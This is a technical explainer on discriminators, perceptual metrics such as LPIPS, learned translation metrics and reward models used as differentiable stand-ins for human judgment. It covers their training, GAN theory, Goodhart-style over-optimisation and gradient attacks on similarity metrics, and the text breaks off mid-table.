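# Discriminators and perceptual metrics as learned, differentiable stand-ins for human judgment

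## How a learned judge becomes a training signal

A learned judge is a neural network whose score stands in for a person's opinion of an image, a sentence or a recording. Engineers build these networks mostly to train other networks. The generator (the network in training) produces an output, the judge scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that later outputs score higher. The discriminators of generative adversarial networks work this way, as do the perceptual distances common in image restoration, the quality metrics of machine translation research, and the reward models that companies use to fine-tune chatbots. All of them rely on the score continuing to track human opinion as the optimiser pushes it upward, which does not always happen.

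### Cheap formulas and expensive people

The older way to train an image generator is to minimise a formula, usually the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the generated image's pixels and the target's. This takes very little computation and supplies a gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how the error would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. But blurry images can get a low error. In super-resolution, which turns a small image into a large sharp one, many different sharp images could have produced the same small one. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) points out that minimising squared error leads to the pixel-wise average of those candidates, and averaging many sharp textures blurs them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual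 Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) gives blurring as the well-known example of a change that looks large to people but produces a small squared error. Squared error can also be large when people still see a likeness. *Identifying and Mitigating Flaws of Deep Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Sjögren, Pihlgren and colleagues, 2022) observes that inverting a black-and-white pattern gives every pixel the largest possible error, though a person still recognises the pattern.

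For text, the standard formula is BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences, usually up to four words long, a machine translation shares with a human reference translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (Stap, 2025) describes two safeguards. BLEU penalizes translations that are too short, and it limits how often a repeated phrase can count so that a system can't raise its score by repeating itself. But a good paraphrase that uses different words still scores low. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) measured how well sentence-level BLEU agreed with human ratings on data from the 2017 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.32 over seven language pairs. The problem remains with better translation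 systems. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU performed close to random against human judgments of translations from Spanish into Esperanto, though it did moderately well from Esperanto into Spanish.

People can judge a generator's output directly during evaluation, although Sellam and colleagues note that crowdsourced ratings are expensive and too slow for daily development work. Training needs far more ratings. *HumanGAN* (Fujii, Saito and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless used crowdworkers as the judge in training. Its generator produced only two numbers, which set the timbre of a one-second Japanese vowel. People supply no gradient, so the researchers estimated one. They shifted each generated sound's two numbers by a random amount in one direction and then in the opposite direction, and asked listeners which version sounded more natural and by how much. Averaging the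 shifts, each weighted by the listener's answer, gives an approximate gradient. This worked with 2,000 comparisons, from 100 sounds, five shifts per sound and four rounds of training. By comparison, the super-resolution generator of Ledig and colleagues trained for 200,000 rounds on colour patches of 96 by 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers per patch.

A learned judge avoids this problem because people supply the data only once. Engineers fit a network to that data and can then query the network as often as they like.

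### What each kind of judge learns from

The best-known perceptual distance is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced. It starts from a network that someone has already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Feed two images $a$ and $b$ through that network, and each layer $l$ produces a grid of feature vectors, one vector for each position $p$. Scale every vector to length one and write the results as $a^l_p$ and $b^l_p$. The distance is then

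$$\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{p}\left\lVert w_l\odot\left(a^l_p-b^l_p\right)\right\rVert^2 .$$

Here $N_l$ is the number of positions in the layer's grid, $w_l$ holds one weight per feature, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula compares the two images feature by feature at matching positions, weights some features more than others, and averages the results.

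The weights are fitted to human judgments from the BAPPS dataset (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity), which the same researchers collected. It contains about 484,000 judgments on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. For each judgment, a participant saw an original patch and two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. Some distortions were ordinary noise, blur, shifts and compression, some were artefacts from small neural networks, and others were outputs of real algorithms for tasks such as super-resolution and colourisation. A smaller set of judgments, in which people said whether two briefly shown patches were the same, served as a check. To fit the weights, a small auxiliary network takes the two distances and predicts which version the person picked, and training adjusts $w$ to make these predictions match people's choices. For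 VGG, one of the recognition networks they used, this means learning 1,472 numbers while the rest of the network stays fixed.

Most of LPIPS's agreement with human judgment comes from features learned for recognising things, and fitting to the human choices in BAPPS adds only a small correction. Across six test sets, where guessing would score 50%, squared error agreed with people's choices 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, a popular hand-written similarity formula, 63.1%. Features from three recognition networks, with no fitting to the BAPPS choices, scored between 67.0% and 68.9%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. On the outputs of real algorithms, fitting the weights added only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and retraining the whole network on the human choices made agreement worse.

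Learned quality metrics use human judgment more directly, since each is a regression on human ratings. BLEURT takes a reference sentence and a candidate sentence and predicts the rating a person would give the candidate. It is built on BERT, a language network already trained on large amounts of text. A single linear layer converts BERT's summary of the pair into a number, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the human rating. Only a few thousand ratings were usually available for this step, so Sellam and colleagues first trained the network on about 6.5 million artificially altered sentences, made by dropping words, filling gaps, or translating a sentence into another language and back. The targets in that earlier stage included BLEU scores, so BLEURT first learned partly to imitate the metric it replaces. After the full training, its average tau on the 2017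 data was 0.63, compared with 0.32 for BLEU.

COMET (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) takes a source sentence, a machine translation and a human reference. A multilingual network converts each into a vector, and a small regressor predicts the quality score from those vectors and their products and differences. One version was trained on how much editing a person needed to repair a translation, and another on error counts in which a major error weighs five times as much as a minor one and a critical error ten times as much. A third version learned from rankings, and its training moved the vector of the better of two translations closer to those of the source and the reference. On the 2019 WMT data for English to German, the ranking version had a tau of 0.43, compared with 0.25 for BLEU, and it beat BLEU on all eight language pairs with English as the source. In *Open Machine Translation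 for Esperanto*, COMET and a similar metric, MetricX, agreed best with human judgments, although neither had been fine-tuned on Esperanto.

A discriminator involves no ratings at all. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an output $G(z)$, and the discriminator $D$ takes any item and returns the probability that it came from the training data and not from $G$. Both work on the same quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

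$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when the discriminator assigns high probabilities to real examples, and the second is high when it assigns low probabilities to generated ones. Training alternates between one or more updates of $D$ and one update of $G$. With unlimited capacity, the best possible $D$ outputs, at each point, the fraction of examples there that are real. Early in training, when generated examples are easy to spot, the second term is nearly flat and gives $G$ a weak gradient, so in practice one can train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

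People contribute to a discriminator's training only by taking the photographs, writing the sentences or speaking the words it learns from. "Real" then has to stand in for "good", and the two can differ even in a very simple case. Fujii and colleagues mapped which vowel sounds listeners accepted as natural and found that the range extended well beyond the recordings of 199 real speakers. A discriminator trained on those recordings would give lower scores to sounds that people find acceptable.

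The reward model belongs beside these three. It learns from pairwise preferences: a person looks at two outputs and says which is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari games, showing people pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Language-model developers now show pairs of answers to the same prompt. The link from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the network assigns rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ to two outputs, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

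$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

A lead of one point in reward means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, averaged over the data, where $r_c$ is the reward of the chosen output and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the same constant to every reward changes no prediction, because only differences count, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons it has not seen and on downstream results, and never reading its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

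The labels reflect people's biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, mentions labellers who prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or who reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. A reward model that fits such labels perfectly learns those preferences too. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, but random error is easier to handle than these biases because it favours no particular output.

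LPIPS and the reward model are both fitted to choices between two options, but they differ in a way that probably matters a good deal for training. LPIPS measures the distance to a particular original, and BLEURT and COMET likewise compare with a reference, so a generator can score well only by staying close to something a person made, or by producing something the metric wrongly scores as close to it. A reward model usually scores an answer without a reference. So does a discriminator, which compares outputs with a whole body of examples rather than any single one.

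### Three routes from score to generator

Where outputs are continuous, as with pixels or sound samples, the engineer can run backpropagation straight through the judge. If $J$ is the judge's score, $x$ the output and $\theta$ the generator's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}.$$

The first factor comes from the judge and the second from the generator. Ledig and colleagues trained their super-resolution network this way against two judges at once. One was a distance between VGG features, as in LPIPS but without the fitted weights, and the other was a discriminator, whose loss was multiplied by one thousandth. People who rated the results gave them scores closer to those of the original photographs than to those of any earlier method, so the signal did carry something people care about. For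 each 96-by-96 patch, the generator receives 27,648 numbers, one for every colour value, giving the direction and strength of the change. This gradient reflects the judge's mistakes as well as its sound judgments, and nothing in it distinguishes the two.

Some scores, such as PESQ, a standard algorithm for rating speech quality, have no usable gradient. Engineers may then train a network, called a differentiable surrogate, to imitate the score, and backpropagate through that network. The generator then optimises an approximation of a score that itself approximates human judgment, and the surrogate can have errors that the original algorithm lacks.

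Text blocks the direct route for another reason. A generator picks whole words, and there is no slightly larger version of a word for a gradient to point at. The usual answer is to sample: let the generator write several complete outputs, score each, and raise the probability of those that did well. Reinforcement learning rests on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\right],$$

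where $y$ is a sampled output, $r(y)$ its score and $p_\theta(y)$ the probability that the generator produces it. The judge's score enters only as a multiplier, so the judge can be a black box. (Translation researchers have long used a relative of this, minimum risk training, which lowers the expected error over a sample of candidate translations.) Each sample passes on a single number about the judge, and a noisy one for learning purposes, because it applies to the whole output and does not single out the word that earned it. The generator also gets scores only for outputs it already produces now and then. That makes some odd high-scoring input unlikely to turn up early. Over many thousands of samples, though, small biases in the judge add up, since every output that benefits from them becomes a little more likely.

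The last route leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The generator produces $n$ outputs, the judge scores them, and the user keeps the best. Choosing one of 16 candidates conveys at most four bits of information about the judge, and the generator could have produced the winner without it. This route optimises for the judge's score less strongly than the other two, but still enough to distort a ranking. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking of that year's entries may favour systems that re-rank their candidates. Those systems use quality estimation, which scores a translation without a reference, or minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate that agrees best with the others. The organisers based the official ranking on human evaluation.

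### Exploitation

Exploitation occurs when the judge's score rises but quality, as people see it, does not. Researchers also call this hacking or over-optimisation; *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats the over-optimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. Exploitation requires no intent or trickery by the generator, because optimising for the score favours any change that raises it.

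Generators very often exploit a judge through a blind spot, a change in the output that people notice and the judge does not penalise. Squared error, for example, barely penalises blur. Learned judges have blind spots too, and fixing one fault can create a blind spot elsewhere. Sjögren and colleagues moved a region sideways in a set of test images and found that metrics comparing deep features position by position, as LPIPS does, rated plain single-colour images as closer to the original every time. Averaging the features over the whole image fixed this, but it also removes most of the information about where things are, and people would probably say that a large shift matters more than a small one. Comparing by position is too strict and wastes training effort on harmless differences, but only averaging lets a generator make errors without penalty.

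Much depends on whether the judge changes during training. A frozen judge keeps its weights fixed while the generator trains against it, which is how LPIPS and COMET are normally used. A co-trained judge is retrained on the generator's new outputs. Discriminators are co-trained by design, and reward models can be either. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons while their policy (the usual name for a generator under reinforcement learning) was training, and reported that this kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. A frozen judge can become outdated even when no generator is trained against it. Sellam and colleagues worried that a metric fitted to ratings from 2015 might fail to tell apart the best systems of 2019, because translation had improved and the newer outputs no longer resembled the rated ones. A generator in training moves away from the judge's data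 much faster than that, and it moves towards whatever the judge scores highly.

The general principle is Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that optimising a proxy should at first improve the true objective, because the two are correlated over the outputs the generator starts with, but should begin to do harm once training passes the point where that correlation breaks down. A success like that of Ledig and colleagues is consistent with the law, since training may have stopped before that point, or co-training the discriminator may have delayed it.

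Several kinds of evidence help show whether a generator trained against a learned judge is improving or exploiting the judge's flaws. Mathematical results can establish what a judge's gradient could convey to any generator, but they usually rest on assumptions that no real network meets, such as unlimited capacity. In attack studies, researchers search directly for outputs that score well and look bad, or the reverse. Finding one proves that the judge has a flaw, but not that ordinary training would run into it. Training a generator against a frozen judge can show whether it does, provided quality is measured by something other than that judge. Researchers often use a held-out judge, a metric kept out of training, but it will miss the exploitation if it shares the first judge's blind spots. Human ratings do not have this weakness. Public translation contests provide them for systems built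 to win, but those systems differ in so many ways that it is hard to attribute a result to the metric. Listening tests of speech generators are smaller and better controlled. The cleanest way to test whether retraining the judge helps is to train the same generator twice, once against a frozen judge and once against a retrained one, and ask people to assess both.

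## Theory: what a judge's gradient can and cannot tell a generator

We need an experiment to compare a frozen judge with a retrained one, but we can predict part of the outcome with arithmetic. The discriminator is the easiest judge to analyse because we can write down a formula for the best possible discriminator.

### The best possible discriminator

Hold the generator still. Let $p(x)$ be the density of real examples at a point $x$, meaning how often they fall near it, and let $q(x)$ be the density of generated ones. The discriminator's objective then adds up, over all points,

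$$p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x)).$$

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed a discriminator with unlimited capacity. It can take any value at any point, so one can maximise the expression separately at each $x$. Writing $y$ for $D(x)$, the derivative is $p/y-q/(1-y)$. This is zero when $p(1-y)=qy$, which gives

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Suppose one kind of image is three times as common among real photographs as among the generator's outputs. An optimal discriminator scores every such image 0.75. If training then changes the generator until this kind is three times as common among its outputs as among real photographs, the optimal discriminator scores the same images 0.25. The score compares two distributions and is not a general measure of quality. Theis (2024) makes the same objection in *What makes an image realistic?* to using a discriminator to judge a single image, because the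 optimal discriminator depends on the generator being evaluated.

When the generator is perfect, $q$ equals $p$ and the score is 1/2 everywhere. The best and the worst photograph in the training set both get 1/2, and because the gradient is zero, the generator has nothing more to learn from the score. The objective at $D^*$ equals $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the updates act directly on $q$. Practical training meets neither condition, because it stops the discriminator after a few updates and changes $q$ only indirectly, through the generator's weights.

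### When the judge separates too well

Discriminators usually compute an unbounded number $\ell$ and convert it to a probability, $D=1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. Jackson (2021), in *Gradients of GAN Objectives*, explains why the original objective gives bad images such a weak gradient. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $\ell$ is $-D$, so for an image that the discriminator rates at 0.001, its magnitude is a thousandth of the maximum. If the objective uses $\log D$ instead, the derivative is $1-D$, or 0.999 for the same image. But with either objective, the gradient is also multiplied by the slope of $\ell$ with respect to the image, which can vanish too.

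Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argued that this is the normal case for images. A generator that starts from fewer random numbers than an image has colour values can reach only a slice of zero volume in the space of possible images. Natural images very likely occupy such a slice too. The overlap between the two slices is typically negligible, just as two curves in a plane typically cross only at isolated points, if at all. A discriminator can therefore output 1 on practically all real images and 0 on practically all generated ones, with zero gradient around nearly all of them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence then stays at $\log 2$ however close the slices are.

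A trained discriminator only approximates this perfect one. If its values and slopes are within $\varepsilon$ of the perfect discriminator's, the gradient of the original objective that reaches the generator's weights is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the output responds to a change in the weights. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ the limit is about $0.0101M$. To check this in practice, Arjovsky and Bottou trained DCGAN, an early convolutional image generator, for 1, 10 and 25 passes over the data. They froze each version and trained a new discriminator against it. Accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates, even for the 25-pass version, whose images were already remarkably good. The gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates. With the $\log D$ objective the gradients instead grew larger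 and noisier, and applying them made the images worse.

*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) raises a reasonable objection to the theoretical half of this. The generator can receive a gradient even where the loss is level, because each generator update treats the discriminator as fixed and ignores how the best discriminator would change in response. The formula for $D^*$ also determines the discriminator's value only where real or generated examples occur. Its slope depends on neighbouring points, where an unrestricted discriminator may take any value. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a level, perfect discriminator exists, but not that training finds it. Their measurements suggest that training came close for DCGAN, though another architecture could behave differently.

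### Limiting the slope

One remedy is to add random noise to real and generated images alike, which thickens both slices until they overlap. A more popular one is to have the judge measure the Wasserstein distance instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort, in mass times distance, needed to move one distribution onto the other. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) motivates this change with two parallel lines. The real data lie on a vertical segment at horizontal position 0, and the generator's outputs lie on an identical segment at position $\theta$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ at both $\theta=5$ and $\theta=0.01$, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generator's segment. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$, which falls steadily as the segments approach each other.

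It also has a form that a network can approximate:

$$W(p,q)=\max_{f\ \text{with slope at most }1}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[f(x)].$$

For the parallel lines with positive $\theta$, $f$ can be minus the horizontal position. It averages 0 on the real data and $-\theta$ on the generated data, so the gap is $\theta$. Its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere, so the generator gets the same push towards the data from any distance. A network used as $f$ is called a critic, and it outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability.

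Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the slope limit by clamping every weight of the critic to between -0.01 and 0.01, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clamped critics learned overly simple functions, and that gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They replaced the clamp with a penalty in the critic's loss,

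$$10\left(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}D(\hat x)\rVert-1\right)^2,$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real example and a generated one. They then trained 200 randomly chosen architectures on small photographs. With the penalised critic, 189 passed a score of 5.0 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of image quality computed with a recognition network. With the standard GAN objective 42 did. That is a big improvement in reliability, though it was another network that rated the images and not people.

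The slope limit was meant to let the critic estimate the Wasserstein distance, but it probably works for another reason. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) reports that these critics do not come close to the Wasserstein distance between the full distributions, and that approximating the distance between small batches more accurately gives worse images. Part of the problem is finite samples. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) showed that in high dimensions the distance between a simple bell-shaped distribution and a sample drawn from it stays above 1 for any feasible sample size, though ideally it would be near 0. Jackson prefers to view the limit as a regulariser that keeps gradients bounded, and cites experiments by Kurach and colleagues in which a slope-limiting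 technique helped every GAN variant they tried. On either reading, the limit controls the size of the gradient, while its direction still depends on whatever differences between real and generated examples the critic has learned, whether or not people would notice them.

### A generator with one number

A gradient of sensible size can still carry a generator straight past its target. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) studies a GAN small enough to follow by hand, which this example adapts slightly. All the real data sit at 0, and the generator always outputs the number $\theta$. The judge scores any item $x$ as $w\cdot x$, so real data score 0 and the generator's output scores $w\theta$. Training starts from $\theta=-1$ and $w=1$, and each update has step size 0.1.

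With the judge frozen at $w=1$, the derivative of the score $w\theta$ with respect to $\theta$ is $w=1$, so each update adds 0.1 to $\theta$. After 10 steps $\theta=-1+10\times0.1=0$, and the generator matches the data exactly. After 30 steps $\theta=-1+30\times0.1=2$, twice as far from the data as at the start. The score rises throughout, from -1 to 0 to 2, while quality improves until step 10 and then deteriorates. Researchers have measured the same pattern with reward models. The only warning sign is that from step 11 onward the output scores higher than the real data.

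A fixed linear discriminator has no highest-scoring point, so a generator trained against it keeps moving its outputs without limit. When a fixed discriminator does have highest-scoring points, Arjovsky and colleagues note that the generator's best response is to produce only those points. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator can make the generator map many different noise inputs to the same output.

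Now let the judge train too. It maximises the real score minus the generated score, $0-w\theta$, whose derivative with respect to $w$ is $-\theta$. Both sides update at once:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+0.1w,\qquad w\leftarrow w-0.1\theta.$$

The pair $(\theta,w)$ goes from $(-1,\,1)$ to $(-0.9,\,1.1)$ to $(-0.79,\,1.19)$. It passes the data on the eighth step, but by then $w$ has risen to about 1.47, so the push is stronger than ever just when the generator should stop. It overshoots to about 1.59 before $w$ turns negative, at step 24, and sends it back. To see that the pair never settles, square both updates and add them. The cross terms $0.2\theta w$ and $-0.2\theta w$ cancel, which leaves

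$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2+w_{\text{new}}^2=1.01\,(\theta^2+w^2).$$

The distance from the point where both are zero therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$ per step, and over 100 steps by a factor of $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$, from 1.41 to 2.33. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with simultaneous updates the distance grows at every step size, and that in the limit of infinitely small steps the pair circles forever at a constant distance. In their experiments, updating the two sides in turn gave stable cycles, which also did not converge. The judge's scores can also reverse during training. It starts by scoring an output of -1 below the real data, but once $w$ is negative, it scores the same output above the real data.

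Finally, charge the judge $w^2/2$ for having any slope. The derivative of this penalty is $w$, which adds one term to the judge's update:

$$w\leftarrow w-0.1\theta-0.1w.$$

Together, the two updates now form a linear map with determinant $1\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.91$. The map's eigenvalues are complex, so the pair still rotates and, over the long run, shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.91}\approx0.954$ per step. It overshoots once, to about 0.34, and then spirals in.

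| Step | Frozen judge: $\theta$ | Retrained judge: $\theta$, $w$ | Retrained with penalty: $\theta$, $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 | -1, 1 | -1, 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.31, 1.45 | -0.10, 0.67 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.32, -0.97 | 0.28, -0.17 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.56, -2.26 | 0.01, -0.01 |

Retraining the judge keeps the generator within a couple of units of the data, while with a frozen judge it drifts to 9 and beyond. But for the generator to settle, the judge's slope must also fade to 0 as the generator approaches the data, consistent with the ideal discriminator, which outputs 1/2 everywhere. The penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues pulls the slope towards 1 instead. Mescheder and colleagues found that training with this penalty does not converge on their tiny example, although it has worked well on real images.

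For full-sized networks, Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence with a zero-slope penalty only when training starts close enough to the solution. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on StackedMNIST, a set of digit images that fall into 1,000 equally common kinds. Training diverged early when they penalised the discriminator's slope on real images alone, although this should have been enough according to the local theory. This is probably because generated images look nothing like real ones at that stage, so a penalty on real images does little to constrain the discriminator's behaviour on generated ones. Training was stable when they penalised the slope on both.

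### A judge of limited size

But stable training did not make the outputs diverse. Huang and colleagues' generator produced only 693 of the 1,000 kinds of image when trained with the classic objective. They attributed this to the single boundary that a classic discriminator draws between real and generated images, because a generator can succeed by moving all its outputs just across that boundary at one place. With a relativistic objective, which scores each generated image against a real one, the generator produced all 1,000 kinds. Arjovsky and Bottou had found a related bias in the $\log D$ objective. With an ideal discriminator, its gradient heavily penalises images that look fake but hardly penalises leaving out whole types of real image.

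Arora and colleagues proved that part of the problem comes from the discriminator's limited size. Suppose a discriminator has $p$ adjustable weights ($p$ is now a count, not a density) and we draw roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ real images at random, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With high probability, no discriminator of that size can separate this sample from the full real distribution by more than $\varepsilon$. This is because there are only so many meaningfully different discriminators of a given size, so a large enough sample gives an accurate average score for all of them at once. A generator that only reproduced a memorised sample would therefore leave the discriminator's output close to 1/2, as a perfect generator would. Giving the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its own capacity.

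"Few distinct outputs" can still mean billions. For a discriminator with 24 million weights, about the size in Huang and colleagues' experiments on faces, and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem gives 2.4 billion images, more than most training sets contain. But the number of images needed grows only in proportion to the discriminator's size, whereas the number of distinct kinds of image in the world could be exponential in the number of pixels. The theorem shows that a generator with limited variety can satisfy the discriminator, but it does not show that gradient training will find one.

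### Looking real and staying close to the original

A discriminator's score favours outputs that look real, and a perceptual distance such as LPIPS favours outputs close to the original. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) proves that these two aims conflict.

Suppose an original is equally likely to be +1 or -1 and the damaged copy gives no information about which. Always answering 0 gives a squared error of 1, the lowest possible average, but the answer never looks real because no original is 0. Guessing +1 or -1 at random always looks real, but the guess is off by 2 half the time, so the average squared error is $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot4=2$. If a restorer guesses on a fraction $f$ of occasions and answers 0 on the rest, the average error is $1+f$, and an ideal observer can tell originals from restorations with probability $1-f/2$. At $f=0.5$, the error is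 1.5 and the observer is right 75% of the time.

Blau and Michaeli showed that a frontier of this kind exists for any measure of distance to the original, including distances between VGG features. LPIPS also fits their definition. The conflict tends to be milder for distances that capture an image's content better. For squared error, perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum error, and the ±1 example requires exactly twice. Unrealistic output can also arise without averaging. When Blau and Michaeli denoised handwritten digits mixed with some blank images, minimising squared error gave the usual blur, while choosing the single most probable answer gave more and more blanks as the noise increased.

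They also compared 16 super-resolution methods, using an automatic score for realism and six different distances to the original. Whichever distance they used, no method had both the best realism and the smallest distance, and among the methods nearest the empty region, better realism went with a larger distance. A perceptual loss could therefore fail even if its distance matched human similarity judgments exactly, because it would still favour unnatural images if a generator minimised it far enough. Far from the frontier, a generator can improve both realism and distance, and a falling distance does tend to mean better-looking pictures. Near it, engineers have to trade one against the other. They can set the balance by adding a discriminator's loss to the distance, as Ledig and colleagues did, and adjusting the weight of that loss. Medical imaging may call for a different weight from holiday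 photographs.

### Ideal observers and actual people

The ideal observer in these proofs has unlimited capacity and can detect statistical differences that no person would see. When a discriminator detects such a difference, part of its gradient goes toward correcting it. Arora and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may therefore be an advantage. If human vision works like a network of moderate size, a generator that can fool a comparable discriminator should produce images that look realistic to people, even without matching the true distribution. This is a conjecture about vision, and it covers how the images look but not how varied they are. Blau and Michaeli left open which measure of difference between distributions best matches human perception. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), which applies their framework to compression, still describes robust quality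 measurement without a reference image as a longstanding challenge.

Theis does offer a definition of a judge that would work on a single item and would not depend on the generator. High probability alone is not enough. If a coin is very slightly biased towards heads, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, which nobody would take for a normal result. Theis proposes

$$U(x)=-\log_2 P(x)-K(x),$$

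where $P(x)$ is the probability of the item under the real distribution, $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, and a large $U$ means unrealistic. With a fair coin, every sequence of 1,000 tosses has $-\log_2P=1000$. An irregular sequence needs a program of about 1,000 bits, so $U$ is near 0. A very short program prints 1,000 heads, so $U$ is close to 1,000. No algorithm can compute $K$ in general, and practical judges can only approximate it.

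The theorems are least useful for frozen judges trained on human ratings, such as COMET or a reward model, because they describe judges that are optimal for their objective, while a frozen judge's problems come from its particular mistakes. In the one-parameter example, the mistake is a straight line and easy to see, but in a network with millions of weights, the mistakes depend on the training data and architecture, and no formula locates them. Theis argues that this makes a judge for optimisation much harder to build than a detector, because the judge has to handle any unrealistic example the optimiser might reach, and its weaknesses often appear only once optimisation begins.

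## Attack studies: raising a judge's score without raising quality

An attack study searches for the mistakes of a frozen judge without training a generator. The researcher takes one finished output, usually an image, and edits it to change the judge's score without changing the quality people perceive. The edit follows the gradient of the score with respect to the output, which is also used to train generators. But an attacker can adjust every pixel separately, while a generator can change its output only by changing its weights.

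The most common method is projected gradient descent, which repeats the update

$$x_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}\left(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_t)\right)\right).$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $J$ is whatever the attacker wants to raise. The sign function makes every colour value move up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. The clip function keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of its starting value, so the total change stays hard to see.

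These small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. If $g_i$ is the slope of $J$ with respect to the $i$-th colour value, moving every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises $J$ increases it by roughly $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$. A colour patch of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If the slopes are all equally steep, random noise of the same strength typically shifts $J$ by only $1/\sqrt{12{,}288}$ as much, or about 1/111, because most of its contributions cancel. So a judge's scores can match human judgments well on ordinary noise and still be badly wrong on a pattern built from the judge's own gradient.

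### Overturning a similarity judgment

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tried this on LPIPS and several other metrics. They used the BAPPS comparisons of two distorted patches and kept the 12,227 on which everyone agreed. LPIPS built on AlexNet, an early recognition network, gave the same answer as people on 92.4% of these. The researchers then edited the patch that the metric had ranked closer until it ranked the other one closer. If $s$ is the metric's distance from the original to the edited patch and $s_o$ the distance to the other patch, they maximised

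$$J=\left(\frac{s_o}{s_o+s}-1\right)^2 .$$

This rises whenever $s$ does, and the update uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack in effect increases the patch's distance from the original under the metric. Each colour value could change by at most about 4 of 255 brightness levels. A second attack changed a single pixel, chosen by trial and error using only the metric's scores.

| Metric | Correct judgments overturned by the gradient attack | Overturned by changing one pixel |
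|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 24% | 43% |
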